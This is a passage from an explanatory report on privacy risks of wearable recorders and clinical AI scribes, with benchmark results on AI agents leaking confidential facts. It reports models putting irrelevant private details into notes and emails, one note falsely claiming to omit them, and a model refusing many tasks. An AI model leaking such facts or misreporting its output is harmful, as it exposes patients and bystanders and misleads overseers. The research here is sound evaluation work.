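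The buffer lets a correct detection apply to what people have already said, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate. If the detector misses one in ten confidential conversations, the device saves those conversations in full. If the classification is still uncertain when the buffer fills up, the device can save the audio, erase it or ask the wearer, who may not look at her wrist in time.

Amazon says that Bee also keeps no audio, because it processes conversations in real time and never stores the sound. But Bee does keep the transcript, so the lawyer's advice remains in writing until the worker deletes it.

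Amazon also says that only customers can read their transcripts unless they choose to share them, and Bee's home page describes encryption that only the user controls. If that is accurate, it would help the worker answer the argument that she disclosed the advice to the company. Bee also promises on its product page not to share data with third parties, but BGR reports that its privacy notice allowed it to share data with outside AI services. The notice, dated September 2025, also said that Bee had shared limited data with advertisers.

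### Removing speech from the audio

Some assistants use sound but don't need speech. A device that detects falls by sound, for example, can remove speech in every setting, so it never has to identify which conversations are confidential.

The system in *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* converts sound into a map of its loudness at each pitch and moment. A neural network estimates which parts of the map are speech and turns them down, then the system converts the map back into sound. A kettle boiling behind a conversation should remain audible, whereas muting the recording would remove both. The researchers trained the network on artificial sound mixtures, so they didn't have to record anyone's conversations at home.

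They tested it on a general collection of environmental sounds and on recordings from one home. These results are for speech 5 decibels louder than the background, within the usual range for everyday conversation. The F1 scores measure how well a classifier could still recognize the sound or household activity.

| Method | Words recovered, general sounds | F1, general sounds | Words recovered, home | F1, home |
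|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 89.0% | 0.23 | 89.2% | 0.18 |
| Muting whenever speech is detected | 4.5% | 0.32 | 9.1% | 0.05 |
| Speech removal | 5.2% | 0.57 | 6.8% | 0.66 |
| No added speech | 2.2% | 0.69 | 3.0% | 0.80 |

Speech removal let through about as few words as muting but kept far more of the other sounds. It also made voices hard to identify. A program that matched voices to stored samples had an error rate of about 5% on the unprocessed general sounds and 44% after speech removal. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

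The evidence from real homes is more limited. After processing, one detector's estimate of the share of audio containing speech fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and another's fell from 20% to 10.6%. The researchers could not measure how many words remained, because Whisper invented words even in recordings where no detector found speech. They also did not test an attacker who trains a speech recognizer on the processed audio. Earlier work suggests such an attacker would recover more.

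A notetaker can't remove speech all the time, since its purpose is to keep the words. CONCORD's owner-only recording does this partially, by removing everyone's speech except the owner's. A wearable could switch to removing all speech when it detects signs of a confidential setting. It could still pick up footsteps, a door or street noise, and might use these sounds to detect that a consultation had ended, without keeping what anyone said.

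### Storing sound features without words

A device can go further and never store playable sound. It calculates measurements such as pitch and loudness, saves those, and discards the audio.

*VoxCare* (Feng, Avramidis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 255 hospital workers who wore small phones during a ten-week study. The phones processed 20 seconds of sound each minute and stored features of it, from which the researchers could estimate how often people spoke and how agitated they sounded. Day staff had about 4.0 periods of talking an hour and night staff 3.6. The system could not show what anyone had said, so it would be no use for writing notes.

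Feng and colleagues trained a model on public recordings and some of their own meetings to separate the wearer's speech from other people's. Its errors amounted to 13.5% to 28.8% of the speaking time, depending on the recordings. Its accuracy in the hospital was hard to check because they had no audio from there, for the same privacy reasons that led them to store only features.

Sound features can still reveal words. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* cites the Kirigami project, where speech recognizers trained on common sound features had an average word error rate of 44%, which means they got more than half the words right. VoxCare stores a compact set of features from the same general family. It skips two thirds of each minute, but whether someone could recover words from the rest is an open question.

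Filtered audio can also reveal who was speaking. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) tried to infer age, gender and accent from audio after applying several privacy filters. Kirigami's filter, which removes speech segments, hid words best but leaked the most about the speaker at the setting they used. Their alternative drops features closely tied to the voice, such as pitch and the resonances of the throat and mouth, and keeps general ones, such as overall energy. They report 60.6% less leakage about speakers than existing methods, and 81% accuracy at recognizing environmental sounds.

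### Recording by default or by permission

When no control makes clear whether the device should record, it uses its default setting. The default can be to record unless the device detects a confidential setting, or to stay off unless someone gives permission.

The case for recording by default is that people often can't tell in advance which conversations they will want a record of, and those who most need a memory aid may be the most likely to forget to start it. Bee's home page quotes one customer with hearing loss and another with ADHD who rely on the device. The company chose these reviews, but the need they describe is plausible.

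Permission also protects people less if they grant it without thinking. Negi and Beshane cite research in which most Android users granted apps permissions without understanding what the permissions covered. If a recorder asked for permission before every conversation, its wearer would probably start tapping "yes" out of habit.

The argument for requiring permission is that the device can't expose a conversation it never recorded, even if it fails to detect that the conversation is confidential. Suppose the worker has 300 ordinary conversations a month that she would like to keep, and 2 confidential ones. If the device needs her permission, assume that she never records the confidential conversations but forgets to start the device for 30% of the others, losing 90. A device that always records keeps all 300 but also captures both confidential conversations. It is the better choice only if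 capturing a confidential conversation is less than 45 times as bad as losing an ordinary one.

If the device also has a detector that stops the recording in 80% of confidential conversations and mistakenly in 5% of ordinary ones, it captures an average of 0.4 confidential conversations a month and loses 15 ordinary ones. Recording by default is then better as long as capturing a confidential conversation is less than about 188 times as bad as losing an ordinary one. A good detector therefore considerably strengthens the case for recording by default, but someone about to sue her employer could reasonably put the ratio above 188.

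The wearer benefits from a complete record, but her doctor, her sister and anyone else within range share the harm if the device records something it should not. A button press gives only the wearer's permission, so it does not address the harm to the others.

For a general-purpose wearable, requiring permission to record is the better default until its maker can show that its detector works in real consultations and that the device acts on what it detects. It also matters how long permission lasts. One press on a Bee can permit recording until the next press or a long enough silence, and with the timer set to 24 hours, a press at breakfast could cover the doctor, the lawyer and the evening at home. If permission expired at the end of each conversation, the worker would have to give it more often, but if she forgot, she would usually just have no notes on an ordinary conversation, such as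 one at lunch.

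## Clinical scribes, and who decides when to record

Clinicians already ask the patient's permission to use a clinical scribe, switch it on for one visit and switch it off afterwards. At present, the clinician is also nearly always the one who has to notice when the patient wants to keep part of the visit off the record.

### From consent to signed note

Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, describe a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Forty-six clinicians used DAX Copilot, a scribe from the Microsoft subsidiary Nuance, through the medical-records app on a phone. Microsoft's *Introduction to Dragon Copilot* sets out much the same routine for a newer product. If the injured worker's doctor used one of these scribes, her visit would go roughly like this:

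| Stage | What the doctor has to judge | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Whether the scribe suits this patient and problem | Nothing |
| Consent | Who is in the room, and whether they all agree | Nothing |
| Start | When to begin recording | Records after the doctor presses a button |
| During the visit | Whether a topic or a new arrival calls for a pause | Keeps recording |
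| End | When the visit is over | Drafts a note, usually within a minute |
| Review and signature | What is wrong, missing or too private for the record | Revises the draft on request, in some products |

Clinicians also pause the recording manually. Microsoft's *Record a patient conversation* suggests stopping and restarting the recording if, for example, the patient wants to keep a sensitive topic out of it. Microsoft also tells clinicians to review and validate everything the software generates before it enters the medical record.

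Doctors have a reason to keep the scribe running during a sensitive visit, since turning it off probably means more typing. In the Pennsylvania trial, time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. They also have a legal reason to be careful about consent, because patients have sued the California health systems Sharp, Sutter and MemorialCare over recorded visits.

A doctor can also forget to stop the recording. According to Nuance's *DAX Copilot FAQs*, the app keeps recording for up to 75 minutes while the phone is locked. That is long enough to capture several 15-minute visits by patients who never agreed to be recorded.

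### What scribes do automatically

Some scribes start recording automatically. Denti.AI's *Auto-Start Recording* describes an optional setting that begins capturing audio as soon as the user opens a patient's visit in the software. Users don't have to remember to press record, but the recording starts whether or not a consultation is taking place. Someone who opens the visit over lunch to check a detail would record any conversation nearby. And unless the user asks for consent before opening the visit, recording will begin before the patient has agreed to it.

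The automatic stops are just as simple. DAX Copilot pauses for incoming phone calls, and Medscape's scribe stops only when the user stops it or something like a phone call interrupts (*Will the Scribe recording stop after a period of silence*, 2024). None of these triggers depends on what the patient is talking about. Other vendors may offer more, but there seems to be no published test of a commercial scribe that recognizes a sensitive topic and pauses.

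A scribe could instead record everything and leave the private parts out of the note. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on standardized primary care visits. All six ignored background noise, but only one effectively filtered out interruptions and extraneous conversation. Two did poorly with multiple speakers. The study didn't test privacy, but a scribe that can't filter out irrelevant conversation is unlikely to filter out private information.

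Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, tested privacy directly, using language models rather than finished products. They had another model add a passage to transcripts of ten patients' visits about someone the patient knew, such as a cousin's anxiety medication or a boss's religious views. Combining six relationships with seven topics for each patient gave 420 transcripts. None of the added details mattered to the patient's care, so a good note would leave them out.

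Six models from 2024 then wrote notes from the transcripts. These are the results for notes in the standard format, which has separate sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan:

| Instructions | Notes containing details about the other person, across models |
|---|---|
| Write the note | 14–28% |
| Write it, including only what is relevant to the patient's care | 7–21% |
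| Write it, then edit it "to preserve privacy" | 12–33% |
| Write it, then edit it to keep only what is relevant to care | 2–6% |

A specific rule applied in a separate step was much more useful than a vague request for privacy. However, notes edited in that step contained 5 to 15 percentage points fewer of the reference note's facts than notes written with no privacy instruction. Chim and colleagues also tried letting the models put irrelevant material in a section called "Other", which ordinary code then deleted. Combined with the relevance rule, this left details in 6 to 14% of notes and reduced completeness only slightly.

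The models usually identified the norm correctly when asked, even though their notes broke it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered that such details did not belong in the patient's record, yet included them in 20% of its standard-format notes when it had no privacy instruction. One note in the study mentioned "Lisa from accounting" and her mental health issues, followed by an assurance that the note did not include them. Speech models show a similar gap between recognizing a privacy cue and acting on it.

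Newer models would probably leak less, and a doctor would normally edit the draft. But the test used only clearly irrelevant details, and some details are harder to judge. The worker's sister once had trouble with the same painkiller, for example, and the doctor might reasonably want that in the note.

The relevance rule also does little to protect the patient's own secrets, because those often matter to care. A model that followed it perfectly would keep the worker's admission that she takes more painkillers than the label allows, which may be what she most wants left out.

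### When physicians leave the scribe off

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, published in November 2026, examines how doctors decide when to record. Researchers from the University of Toronto interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area in the fall of 2024. They shadowed five in their clinics and asked the other 12 to describe a typical visit step by step. Most of the physicians had used scribes for less than six months, and 14 were satisfied with theirs.

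Seven physicians described patients who seemed to hold back or who wanted the scribe turned off. One patient agreed to the scribe at first but later asked the physician to turn it off. Another refused even though the physician promised to delete the recording. The physician thought this patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion of him, in which case no deletion policy would have helped.

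When some physicians expected a visit to be stressful or sensitive, they left the scribe off without waiting for the patient to object, and never mentioned it. They had no formal policy and relied on how well they knew the patient and how the patient seemed that day. The researchers don't report how many physicians did this or how often.

Patients with the most sensitive problems may get less complete notes because of this discretion. The researchers suggest labeling each note with the scribe that produced it, if any, so that later readers can allow for the difference. But if a doctor uses a scribe for every visit except one, readers could infer from the missing label that something sensitive came up.

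Ten physicians described stray material in their notes. In one case, a man said that his wife's leg hurt too and that she wanted to talk to the doctor. The scribe put her leg pain in his record. In another, a patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis.

Fourteen described the reverse problem, where a scribe left out something important because nobody had said it aloud. One physician discussed weight loss and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and it was missing from the note.

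Physicians can also deliberately leave things unsaid while the scribe is recording. One told a patient about a lump that needed investigation, but waited until after the visit to write that it looked concerning. KFF Health News likewise reports that doctors may adjust what they say for the scribe during sensitive physical exams. Anything left unsaid stays out of the recording, but the doctor then has to remember to add it to the note. Five of the Toronto physicians said they remembered visits less well when a scribe took the notes.

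The counts show how many physicians described each problem, not how common it was. The researchers interviewed no patients, so the reasons given for patients holding back are the physicians' guesses. The researchers also left the room whenever a physician decided not to use the scribe, so they never observed the visits physicians considered too sensitive to record.

### What patients know when they agree

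Asking for consent takes time. One Toronto physician, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, spent two to five minutes explaining the scribe to new patients in visits that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The physician also couldn't fully answer patients' questions about where the data went.

What patients are told about a scribe can affect whether they consent to it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who had already had visits with a scribe. With a brief description of the technology, 84 (81.6%) consented. With a longer description that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) did.

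These patients were apparently responding to sample texts in an online survey, and they might have answered differently in front of a doctor. The longer text also added several facts at once, so the result doesn't show which of them changed people's minds. The vendor's involvement is a likely candidate, since 59% did not want their data shared with the vendor, which is unavoidable when a scribe runs on the vendor's servers.

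Refusals are much rarer in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser Permanente evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after standard notices or a spoken explanation. This low rate is weak evidence that patients have no objection. Those who accepted may have been happy with the scribe, but a sign on the wall tells people little about data storage, and refusing is awkward. One of the 18 clinicians in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

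Many British patients may not get to choose whether a scribe records them. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used scribes. Of those 141, 63% routinely asked for consent, and most of those who asked said that no more than a tenth of patients declined. One GP relied on notices around the practice. Another saw no need to ask, having never asked before dictating a letter into a Dictaphone. The comparison is poor because a Dictaphone records only the doctor.

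Patients who agree to be recorded may still say less. In the New York survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports less reluctance at a British fracture clinic, where 16 of 54 patients expected to be less open and 24 disagreed. Fractures are probably a less sensitive subject than those in the New York survey.

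Both studies suggest that a single consent should not cover every visit. At the fracture clinic, 24 patients wanted doctors to ask every time they used a scribe, and only six were content to consent once for all future visits. Lawrence and colleagues propose a partial opt-in, under which a patient could accept the scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. Software could enforce this fairly easily when appointments are labeled by type. But if a patient who came in with a sore throat starts talking about suicide, the doctor would still have to notice and pause the scribe.

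### Mental health visits

The case for leaving scribes off is perhaps strongest in therapy, but there is a case for using them too. One Toronto physician said that mental health patients felt more heard when the doctor wasn't typing.

The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* reports on therapists at Kaiser Permanente, which uses a scribe called Abridge. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker there, refuses to use it with her patients because she believes recording changes how people behave in therapy. She also says managers recommend the scribe to therapists who fall behind on notes, which she considers coercive. Marcucci-Morris is a union steward and sits on a bargaining committee, so she is not a neutral witness, but a therapist pressured to use a scribe has less freedom to decide whether to record each session.

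Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser social worker, was a patient at her own appointment when the doctor told her the scribe would be on, without asking her permission. She refused and the doctor stopped the recording, but she sensed enough discomfort afterwards that she later changed doctors. Kaiser told reporters that it records no one without their knowledge and consent, keeps recordings for no more than 14 days and does not train AI models on the data.

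HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on what a patient said in a private counseling session. A clinic generally needs the patient's written authorization to disclose them. The extra protection applies only if the therapist keeps these notes separate from the rest of the record, and it doesn't cover diagnoses, symptoms, medication or treatment plans. A scribe's draft that goes into the main chart therefore gets only the ordinary protection. It is unclear whether a vendor's transcript of the session would count as psychotherapy notes.

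Federal courts also recognize a privilege for confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist. A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, also restricts when records from federally assisted addiction treatment programs can be disclosed or used against the patient in court. It would not usually cover the worker's admission about painkillers, because she made it to an ordinary doctor.

### Teenagers seen with and without a parent

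Suppose a 15-year-old sees a doctor about headaches, with her mother in the room. The doctor then asks the mother to wait outside, and the girl says she is taking birth control pills. If the scribe records the whole visit, it will probably put both parts into one note. Her mother may then read it on the patient portal, the website where patients and often parents can see medical records.

A microphone could pick up the change, since one voice drops out and a door closes. But the scribe would also need data showing that the mother can read the note. In terms of contextual integrity, the problem is who receives the information. The girl's doctor needs to know about the pills, so a rule that kept only relevant information would leave them in the note.

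Every American state lets minors consent to at least some kinds of care, though the ages and services vary. When a minor has lawfully consented alone, HIPAA generally gives the minor control over information about that care, but it defers to state law on whether a parent may see it.

In *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals*, adolescents and caregivers both advised clinicians to keep confidential discussions out of the notes, and some suggested that the clinician and the adolescent decide together what to exclude. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a Swedish survey in which 41% of portal users aged 15 to 19 wanted to manage who could see their records. It also cites interviews with 23 young people with cancer or blood disorders who had no such concerns, possibly because their parents were already so involved in their care.

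*Pediatric oncology healthcare professionals’ attitudes to and awareness of regulations* describes workarounds in which staff leave information out of the record, delay its release or communicate outside the record system. These all depend on the clinician deciding what to write, but a scribe includes the confidential part in the draft unless someone takes it out. The safest course is probably to stop the recording when the parent leaves and type the rest of the note.

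### Relatives and intensive care

A relative who stays in the room causes a different problem. The software may attribute a remark to the wrong person, for example by recording a husband's drinking as his wife's. In the British survey, 38% of GPs who used scribes reported more errors in consultations with several patients or carers present, a larger share than for any other kind of consultation.

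A patient may also need protection from a relative. Lawrence and colleagues cite legal and ethical commentary that scribes may be inappropriate when a patient discusses violence by a partner. Even an accurate note could be dangerous if the partner can open the patient's portal account.

An office visit has a set start and end, and the doctor can see who comes in. In intensive care, staff discuss patients on rounds, at shift changes and in family meetings, and people join and leave throughout. For *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 clinicians at UCLA before the hospital had introduced scribes for inpatients. The clinicians pointed out that consultants and relatives often walk in halfway through a discussion. Some doubted that anyone could keep repeating a spoken consent request, so the researchers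 suggest a visible signal that the scribe is recording.

A light notifies newcomers of the recording but doesn't obtain their agreement, and it doesn't help patients who can't understand it. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, a junior doctor pointed to ward patients with dementia or delirium, who may be unable to consent.

Several of the UCLA clinicians most wanted the scribe for goals-of-care conversations, in which doctors discuss with patients or families what treatment should achieve and whether to attempt resuscitation. These conversations are among the most private in a hospital, but they are also long and complicated, and one nurse complained that sparse notes can leave staff unsure why a patient no longer wants resuscitation. An assistant that always stopped recording for sensitive subjects would therefore miss the conversations these clinicians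 most wanted it to document.

### Choose, capture, check

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, turns much of this into a routine for clinicians:

- *Choose*, before the visit, whether to use the scribe, considering consent, who will be present and how sensitive the discussion is likely to be.
- *Capture* what matters during the visit by saying findings aloud and identifying speakers, and pause for anything that should stay out.
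- *Check* the draft against the visit for missing, invented or misattributed statements.

Kuhn advises more caution when several relatives are present, when the patient is distressed or cognitively impaired, and when the visit needs an interpreter. Some of these situations also make the scribe less accurate, so a doctor worried only about errors would often still leave it off when caution is needed.

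Choosing when to record and pausing the scribe protect confidentiality better than checking the note afterward, because the vendor may still hold a recording or transcript after the doctor edits it. Checking is also hard. Kuhn cites a test of five scribes on simulated visits in which about three quarters of the errors were omissions, which are harder to spot than wrong statements.

Kuhn based his framework on a literature review and reports no trial of it. None of these studies measured how well clinicians choose when to record, either. Some of the New York clinicians described a "gut feeling" for which patients wouldn't like the scribe. That feeling is also a form of detection, and doctors would rarely find out when it missed a patient who wanted the scribe off, said nothing and left something out.

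There is even less evidence that software can recognize a consultation. A scribe does not need to, because the clinician has already opened the patient's file and pressed record. Kaiser's 2.5 million uses show that people can run a recorder in a known medical setting with few refusals, but not that the worker's wristband would detect that it had entered one.

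## What assistants later disclose from a confidential setting

If the wristband missed the ten o'clock appointment, its app will hold a transcript of the whole visit by evening. The worker then tells the app, "Let Marcus know I'm off sick and when I'll be back." Marcus is her manager. Suppose the doctor has told her to stay off work until Monday and to lift nothing heavier than 20 pounds for two weeks after that. A good email might read:

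> Hi Marcus, I'm off work on medical advice until Monday. For the two weeks after that, I can't lift anything over 20 pounds. I can send you a doctor's note if you need one.

The email includes one fact from the consultation, the lifting limit, because Marcus needs it to plan her shifts. If the assistant had withheld everything from the clinic, she would be lifting boxes again on Monday. The email leaves out the diagnosis, the painkillers, her sister's history and the visit to the lawyer.

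The diagnosis could reach the email through the assistant's memory. Many assistants save short statements about the user, and *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular design that puts these statements in front of each new conversation. If the app has saved "takes more painkillers than the label allows", the model will have that sentence when it writes to Marcus. People rarely choose what an assistant remembers. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information among theirs. Taheri also told her interviewees about an assistant that had put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

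An agent can also find the diagnosis by searching. A search for "back to work" might return the transcript, since the doctor discussed returning to work there. The search ranks text by relevance to the request, regardless of whether Marcus should see it, and the transcript may mention the painkillers a few lines from the lifting limit.

Or the diagnosis may be in the app's summary of the day, probably near the top, because it matters most to the worker. If the agent pastes that part of the summary into the email, Marcus gets the diagnosis too. All of this can happen without anyone attacking the assistant or asking it for the diagnosis.

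### How researchers test for this

Most tests of this behavior are based on contextual integrity. The researchers invent a person, a set of facts about them, and a task with a recipient, such as writing an email to a manager. They label each fact as necessary for the task, inappropriate for it, or unclear. The model under test writes the email, and a second model lists the facts the email reveals. The better tests count missing necessary facts as well as leaks, since an assistant could avoid every leak by writing nothing.

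Early tests usually gave the model one secret to keep. In ConfAIde, a test from 2024, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens then extended the approach to agents that use tools.

The labels are the weakest part, because people disagree about privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label each fact ten times in each of three roles: a person who distrusts organizations with personal data, one who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one who is mostly unconcerned. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. Only the clearest violations remain, so the scores barely cover borderline facts, such as whether Marcus should hear that the injury is to her back.

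### Memory that follows the user

CIMemories uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each on subjects such as health, money, legal affairs and relationships. Each person has about 45 tasks, such as writing to a doctor, an employer or a landlord, and a fact that one task requires may be inappropriate to share in another. The researchers included all of a person's facts with every task, using OpenAI's memory format from September 2025, and ran each task five times.

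A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it in any task where it did not belong, on any of the five runs.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leak figures are worst cases, and they measure the share of facts leaked rather than the share of messages that leaked something. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts with one task per person, 9.6% with 40 tasks, and 25.1% when each of the 40 tasks was run five times.

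Small risks add up in the same way for a real user. If each email has an independent chance *p* of leaking a particular fact, the chance that at least one of *n* emails leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Marcus only has to read one email that mentions the worker's painkillers to find out about them. If each email has a 2% chance of mentioning them, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 40 emails will. She could easily send that many about her injury to her employer, her insurer and her landlord.

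GPT-5 often chose the right subject and then shared too much of it. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed but also leaked 14% of those the office didn't need. In the email to Marcus, an assistant would make the equivalent mistake if it recognized that the absence is medical but gave the diagnosis along with the lifting limit.

Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to switch from sharing everything to sharing nothing. Leaks also increased as the memory grew, which is a concern for a device that adds to its memory all day.

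### Agents that work across applications

An agent that can open someone's applications can leak confidential information even without a stored memory. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 models on AgentCIBench, which has 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list, maps, a code editor and a shop. The model can see everything in the workspace, including both the facts its message must contain and those it must leave out.

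Some scenarios put a forbidden item next to a necessary one, as with adjacent calendar entries. Others use information that would be appropriate to share with a different recipient. Most (75 of the 117) rely on a vague request, like "summarise my list", and the worker's instruction to her app is just as vague.

On average, the models included all the necessary facts in 69% of scenarios and leaked something in 68%. How often a model included the necessary facts did not reliably predict how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included them in 97% of scenarios and leaked in 98%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included them in 81% and leaked in 14%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19%, partly because it refused 42% of the tasks. To correct for refusals, Goel and Gurevych divide the leakage rate by the share of tasks the model attempted, which raises GPT-5.4's rate to 32% and leaves Opus 4.7's at 14%.

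These results come from hard cases, because the researchers built the test by running an automated search for scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often an assistant would leak in daily use.

In the main test, the models read the contents of the workspace as text. When Opus 4.7 had to work through the actual screens, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message. In one of them, a user stepping out asked it to send Nora a status update listing what remained on the to-do list. It sent her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people into an update for a colleague. A third run leaked medical information through a calendar action that failed, so a test that scored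 only completed tasks would have missed it.

The newest models still leak. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. These are nine of them:

| Model and agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked on the first run | Leaked on at least one of five runs |
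|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
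| Kimi K3, Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model can leak noticeably more in different software, so a manufacturer can't rely on a score from someone else's product.

AgentCIScope is also deliberately hard. Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked information, and they reworded the instructions to encourage leaks, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked for an update on job applicants that kept the source's wording, and GPT-6 Astra disclosed an applicant's 2017 misdemeanor to the hiring manager.

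The repeated runs suggest that many of the leaks are predictable. Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46% of tasks. If every task had the same 32.5% risk on each run, that figure would have been 86%, so much of the leakage must have come from the same tasks each time. A manufacturer could find those tasks by testing, though it would still miss some of the occasional leaks.

The agents were better at protecting facts that look sensitive. On average, they leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of Social Security numbers, compared with 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Guo and colleagues also found fewer violations of HIPAA than of the general provisions of European data protection law. These results suggest that the worker's diagnosis is less likely to leak. But information from calendars leaked most often, and her calendar lists a two o'clock appointment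 with a lawyer. An agent could keep the diagnosis out of the email and still explain that she missed Marcus's call because she was at a law firm.

### Agents among other agents

Marcus may have an assistant too, and the two assistants could arrange the worker's return between them. CONCORD's disclosure gate is meant for exchanges like this. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) studied what agents reveal to each other in a more sociable setting, a simulated forum modeled on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Its 2,533 agents ran on three sizes of GPT-5. Each had a private profile with about 97 facts about an invented human, and posted freely for 25 simulated days.

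About 2% of the 111,000 posts and replies leaked something from a profile. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked, and 1.6% when it had not. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leaking is contagious and describe the increase as eightfold, although their paper's introduction puts it at 5.1 times. Some of the increase probably comes from the subject of the thread. Leakage ranged from under 2% in some technical communities to over 16% in the community where agents introduce themselves, and agents there would give personal details even if they didn't influence each other.

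In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the forum. They added popular posts that casually revealed details about an agent's human user to some copies, and in some runs told the agent not to disclose private information. The instruction cut the number of posts that leaked private information from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. Most models also leaked more the longer they stayed on the forum.

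The researchers compare a 45% leakage rate for OpenAI's models in this experiment with 20% on CIMemories, and attribute the difference to the social setting. The comparison is weak because the two tests count leaks differently. The judge in this experiment flagged anything that matched the profile, including a name or an employer, and the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound.

If Marcus's assistant mentioned that he had once missed work with a bad back, the worker's assistant might disclose something similar about the worker. This is only a guess, since nobody in this study asked two assistants to arrange anything.

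### Tests based on court decisions

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes some of its labels from judges. It collects privacy cases and uses GPT-4o to split each one into separate flows of information and identify each flow's sender, recipient and other parameters. The model under test reads a case and decides whether a given law permits the disclosure, prohibits it or does not apply. The HIPAA part has 214 real court cases, but the paper lists 86 as permitted, 19 as prohibited and 106 as cases where HIPAA does not apply, which adds up to 211.

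*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on these cases, which include 20 prohibited disclosures. GPT-5.4-mini did best, with 87.8% of its answers correct, but it permitted 11 of the 20. Prohibited disclosures are so rare in this test that a model that never prohibited anything could score 91% by getting every other case right.

A real ruling is a more authoritative label than a language model's opinion, but it settles only the legal question. HIPAA most likely does not apply to the company behind the worker's wristband, so the legally correct label for her email would be "not applicable" no matter what the email revealed. The HIPAA cases are more useful for testing a clinic's own assistant.

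PrivaCI-Bench also tests models' judgments, and models can be much better at judging whether sharing is appropriate than at acting on that judgment. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) paired situations where sharing an image was appropriate with situations where sharing the same image was not. GPT-4o judged 89% of the situations correctly. But when it acted as an agent in the inappropriate ones, it leaked sensitive text 44% of the time and sensitive visual information 90% of the time. GPT-5 did better. This matters for smart glasses, which might store a photograph of the doctor's instructions with the lifting limit and the diagnosis on the same page.

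### Better instructions and training

The easiest remedy is a more specific instruction. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and what would be appropriate for them before writing the message. Leakage on attempted tasks fell from 52% to 16% on average, while the share of messages with all the necessary facts rose from 63% to 86%. CIMemories found little benefit from privacy instructions, but its models were older and its instructions may have been less specific. For clinical notes, Chim and colleagues found that a specific rule about relevance worked much better than a general request for privacy.

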